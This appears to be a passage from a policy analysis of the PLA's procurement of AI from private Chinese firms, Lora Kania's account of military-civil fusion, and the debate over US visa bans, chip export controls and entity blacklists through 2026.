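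Winning a PLA contract is weak evidence of a company's capability. For example, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, had won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. The policy analyst Charles Sun describes the case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), which he wrote for The Diplomat and QOSHE reposted. He argues that speed helps small firms beat the conglomerates but also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. That is plausible, but he has only one case, and the ban also suggests that the PLA checks at least some of its bidders.

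### Is the proportion still "limited"?

Kania told the commission in 2023 that the proportion of Chinese technology companies actively working with the PLA was "likely to remain limited in the near term". Her 2% figure is the share of private high-tech firms that do defence work, while Georgetown's 72% is the share of the PLA's regular AI suppliers that are nontraditional vendors, meaning they don't report state ownership. The two figures don't conflict, because a small fraction of a very large private sector could make up most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers.

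Kania's description of company involvement as "limited" probably still holds for AI if it refers to the share of Chinese companies involved. The 1,560 contract winners, not all of them private, equal only about 7% of the 22,000 licensed firms in Ding's count. Classified work could raise the number, but it would have to raise it a great deal to change that conclusion. But "limited" is now misleading as a guide to whom the PLA buys AI from. Private firms win a large share of the openly advertised contracts, and apparently most of those for DeepSeek-based tools, while state conglomerates still win the bigger ones.

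## What does Kania's account imply for export controls and research security?

If only some Chinese companies and laboratories work with the PLA, an American university or firm runs a much greater risk with some partners than with others. Kania concludes that controls should concentrate on the riskiest institutions and the most sensitive transfers, and not treat everyone Chinese as a suspect. She and Laskai add a tactical reason in Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021). They think cutting economic ties indiscriminately would make it easier for Beijing to attract the companies MCF depends on. A Chinese company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to refuse to work with the PLA.

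### Theft and fusion

Kania and Laskai treat technology theft and MCF as overlapping problems that need different remedies. Kania's 2018 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*, describes two cases from Duke University that help explain why.

In the first, a doctoral student named Liu Ruopeng allegedly took sensitive metamaterials research funded by the US military. He then returned to China, where his Kuang-Chi group later supported the PLA. Kania calls the case extreme. In the second, Duke scientists founded a company called Aqueti and used Pentagon money to develop a very high-resolution camera for naval surveillance. The founder struggled to raise more money in the United States, moved the company to China and found a market among the Chinese police.

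Better laboratory security might have stopped Liu, but it would have made no difference in the Aqueti case, where Kania describes no theft. An export control or an American investor might have kept the camera in the United States.

Kuang-Chi's work with the PLA inside China is MCF proper, and Washington has little power over it. Kania and Laskai argue that American complaints about MCF won't change the strategy and will only prompt Beijing to complain of hypocrisy. They want the United States to act against conduct it can affect, through research security, better cybersecurity in critical industries and reasonable prosecutions.

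Narrow export controls can miss a great deal. In April 2015 the US government barred Nvidia and Intel from selling graphics chips to four Chinese supercomputer centres. Two months later Nvidia began a deep-learning partnership with Sugon, a Chinese company that has also worked on AI for military command and control. Kania says the partnership was mainly commercial, with uses such as biomedical data, and that the ban doesn't appear to have limited it.

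### Proclamation 10043

Donald Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* on 29 May 2020, suspending entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any Chinese body that "implements or supports" MCF. A person has such a tie if the body funds them, or if they have ever worked, studied or done research there. The ban exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of Americans and people in fields that would not help MCF. The secretary of state sets the standards and decides who is covered.

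The proclamation's definition of MCF, which Kania and Laskai reject because they think it describes technology transfer in general, also makes it hard to know whom the ban covers. According to the CNAS brief, several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students, do defence research or have set up programmes for these purposes. All of them arguably support MCF in the ordinary sense. But under the proclamation's definition, a university would count only if it helped obtain foreign technology for the PLA, and far fewer might have done so. The proclamation does not require the State Department to publish a list of the universities it covers.

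Kania and Laskai expected the ban to miss many transfers, because people and companies with no open link to MCF also pass technology to China. They thought it could also discredit research security as a whole if visa refusals looked arbitrary or prejudiced, even if the impression of prejudice was false.

By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). We can't tell from that total how many of the visa holders posed a real risk.

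The proclamation stays in force until a president withdraws it. It outlasted the first Trump administration, and a legal notice from the University of Massachusetts (2020), updated in August 2024, still described the ban in the present tense. The ban probably still applies in 2026.

In 2018, two years before Trump signed broader visa restrictions, Kania proposed closer scrutiny of visa applicants in sensitive fields who had "direct and clear connections" to foreign militaries, governments or intelligence services. An independent reviewer would check the evidence and guard against bias, and nobody would face restrictions because of national origin alone.

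This would still have kept some people out. Kania thought there was a good case for stronger screening of students from the PLA's own universities, and gave several examples from the National University of Defense Technology. At least two of its doctoral students were at American universities in autumn 2017, one of them working on big data, and another of its researchers had recently visited a US national laboratory. The proclamation reaches much further and could cover someone who took a first degree years ago at a civilian university with one military laboratory, unless officials decided that the person's field was harmless.

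However, Kania's own test is less precise than it sounds. China's leading universities are state institutions, so a strict official could find a "connection" to the government in almost any applicant's record. The results would depend heavily on the independent reviewer.

### Kania's recommendations

Kania's 2018 list is her most specific. Besides the visa proposals, she suggested that the government:

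- consider barring researchers who receive more than a certain amount of US military or government money from also taking funds from a foreign military, state firm or "national champion", unless the country is an ally
- review existing research partnerships in strategic technologies that have foreign military or state funding
- raise cybersecurity standards for contractors and laboratories that do sensitive academic work
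- brief universities and companies using case studies of past incidents, and perhaps revive a disbanded FBI advisory board on higher education
- require organisations that recruit scientists for the Chinese state to register as foreign agents, where appropriate

The last of these follows from her view that officials should act against recruiters, not the people they try to recruit. China's Thousand Talents Plan had attracted an estimated 7,000 scientists and researchers by January 2018, typically with a starting bonus of 1 million yuan ($151,000). Kania told The China Project that Beijing created such plans because it feared its best students would go to the United States and stay. American hostility to immigrants therefore helps Beijing get them back. In 2018 she proposed a possible fast track to citizenship for talented researchers, more money for basic research, and new scholarships in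 computer science and quantum information.

She also wanted joint action with allies, since a buyer that fails to acquire a company in the United States can look for a similar one elsewhere. In early 2017 the Chinese appliance maker Midea acquired Kuka, a German robotics company, and Servotronix, an Israeli one. Kania did not say that Washington had blocked Midea first, so these deals are better evidence of how much technology was for sale abroad than of buyers going there after failing in the United States.

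In her 2023 testimony, Kania repeats the advice on research, talent and allies. She also asks the government to make better use of public Chinese sources by giving more resources to the successor of the Open Source Enterprise, the intelligence unit that collected and translated such material. This matters because officials can't target the right institutions without knowing which ones work with the PLA.

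Kania gives very little detail on export controls. One of the seven recommendations in 2023 is to "enhance capacity for a targeted approach to technology protection". The single sentence explaining it describes the difficulty of protecting technology without damaging American research and commerce, but doesn't name a control to adopt or drop. In 2018 she asked Congress to "explore" changes to export controls that would take account of dual-use commercial technology, but didn't specify the changes. In the interview she said that such controls were inherently hard to target as well as one would like. Her account of MCF doesn't establish whether she would approve the sale of a particular chip to a particular Chinese company.

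### Could foreign markets keep firms out of military work?

Kania and Laskai's most original proposal is that Washington try to "drive a wedge" between Beijing and Chinese companies that want to sell abroad, since foreign markets can be worth far more to these companies than anything the PLA offers. Washington would publish clear definitions of unacceptable conduct, and each company would have to show that it had avoided such conduct. Companies with transparent ownership, accountable boards and no MCF work might qualify for faster approval of US investments or export licences. Those with warning signs would face closer scrutiny.

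The threat behind the offer is blacklisting. The best-known blacklist is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Kania and Laskai write that a listing can sink a company's share price overnight and stop its factories. But they add that officials have to monitor companies constantly to keep such lists current, and usually fall behind.

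Their proposal to look harder at any company with an internal Communist Party secretary could defeat the scheme. Their CNAS brief reports that the party has been extending its control through committees inside technology companies. If most large Chinese technology firms have such a committee, few could use the fast lane, even if they avoided the PLA.

Kania had become less hopeful by July 2023, when she said in the interview that there might once have been a chance to offer companies continued access to global markets in return for more openness, but "that ship has sailed to some extent". Such an offer also suits companies like Baidu and Alibaba better than most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers. Many of these suppliers are small, and those with few customers abroad would lose little if they were shut out of the American market.

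### The case for broader controls

Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official in the first Trump administration, believed that China will pass any useful technology it can get to its military. If he was right, an American exporter gains little by checking whether a customer is civilian. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly warned that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military indirectly and even directly.

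This view doesn't depend on Chinese companies having the legal duty that Pompeo wrongly claimed they have. Kania accepts that the party can force a company to hand over a technology if it wants it badly enough. An American seller will rarely find out. Anna Puglisi argued in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China blurs the lines between public and private and between civilian and military, and that American policy has to reflect this. Emily de La Bruyere told a Senate committee in July 2025 that Beijing gets foreign technology partly through academic ties but mainly through ordinary business. If she is right, measures aimed at spies and suspect students would miss most of the technology China acquires.

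Stoff (2025), founder of the Center for Research Security & Integrity, criticises the government's reliance on criminal cases. He says such cases miss most of the threats to American research, especially at early stages, and that China's methods often involve no espionage. This counts against Kania and Laskai's emphasis on illicit conduct, although they also mention conduct that is merely "problematic". Stoff agrees with Kania on public sources. In *Reassessing Threats to US Innovation Posed by China and Implications* (2022), he blamed the government's minimal use of these sources partly on a shortage of Mandarin speakers, and described its existing tools as "whack-a-mole".

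David Feith (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for strict controls in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks computing power will probably decide the AI contest. He cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He wants to preserve that lead by keeping the chips and the machines that make them out of China.

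Some people object that export controls merely push China to build its own industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. His claim about Beijing's motives is well supported, but his examples don't show how much controls have sped up China's efforts, because none of those industries faced comparable ones.

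Feith also sees Chinese smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt. He cites an estimate that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Smuggling on that scale suggests Chinese buyers can't get what they want legally, but it also means a good part of the ban has failed. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that the company's buyers included two universities close to the PLA that were already on the Entity List.

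Open AI models are the strongest argument for the broader approach over Kania's. Checking DeepSeek's partners would not have kept its model away from Norinco, which could download it. Limiting the chips available to every Chinese developer might at least make the published models weaker or harder to run on a large scale.

Such a limit may be compatible with parts of Kania's account. It applies to a broad range of customers but a narrow range of goods, and it doesn't restrict students or most trade. Her writing on MCF doesn't settle whether she would call the limit targeted.

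### Chips and blacklists in 2026

The United States now allows some advanced chips to be sold to China and blocks others. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them in July. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department later set fairly restrictive licensing rules for the H200, and none had reached China by April 2026. Feith suspects that Beijing's resistance was part of the reason. The newer Blackwell chips remained barred from sale to China.

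The ban on Blackwell sales reflects Feith's approach, since it applies to Chinese customers whether or not they have military ties. Licensing the H200 is closer to Kania's, because officials can in principle judge each buyer. The administration left a gap in the controls in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule without formally replacing it. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwells until the Commerce Department stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Chinese firms could still rent computing power on chips in foreign data centres.

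The Entity List fits Kania's approach best because it names particular organisations. According to Feith, however, additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The Commerce Department had briefly introduced an Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, more because of trade bargaining than any theory of MCF.

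The Pentagon also names individual firms in its list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list. In January 2026 testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) noted that the US government had identified Huawei, the drone maker DJI and Hesai as Chinese military companies. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that driverless cars use to map their surroundings. Despite the label, it was still supplying American driverless-car companies, including Amazon's Zoox. The Pentagon had recently concluded that Robosense, another lidar maker, belonged on the list too.

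These lists miss much of the PLA's newer supply base. McFaul and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the nontraditional vendors in their contract data were not under US sanctions. This is a serious problem for Kania's approach, which depends on officials knowing whom to target. Even the Affiliates Rule, which was based on corporate ownership, might not have connected iFlytek Digital to its former parent, iFlytek.

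A rule covering every private high-tech company in China would catch these suppliers, but it would also affect many companies that do no defence work. If the Chinese experts' 2019 estimate that 2% of these companies do defence work is still roughly right, the rule would affect about 49 that do none for every one that does some.
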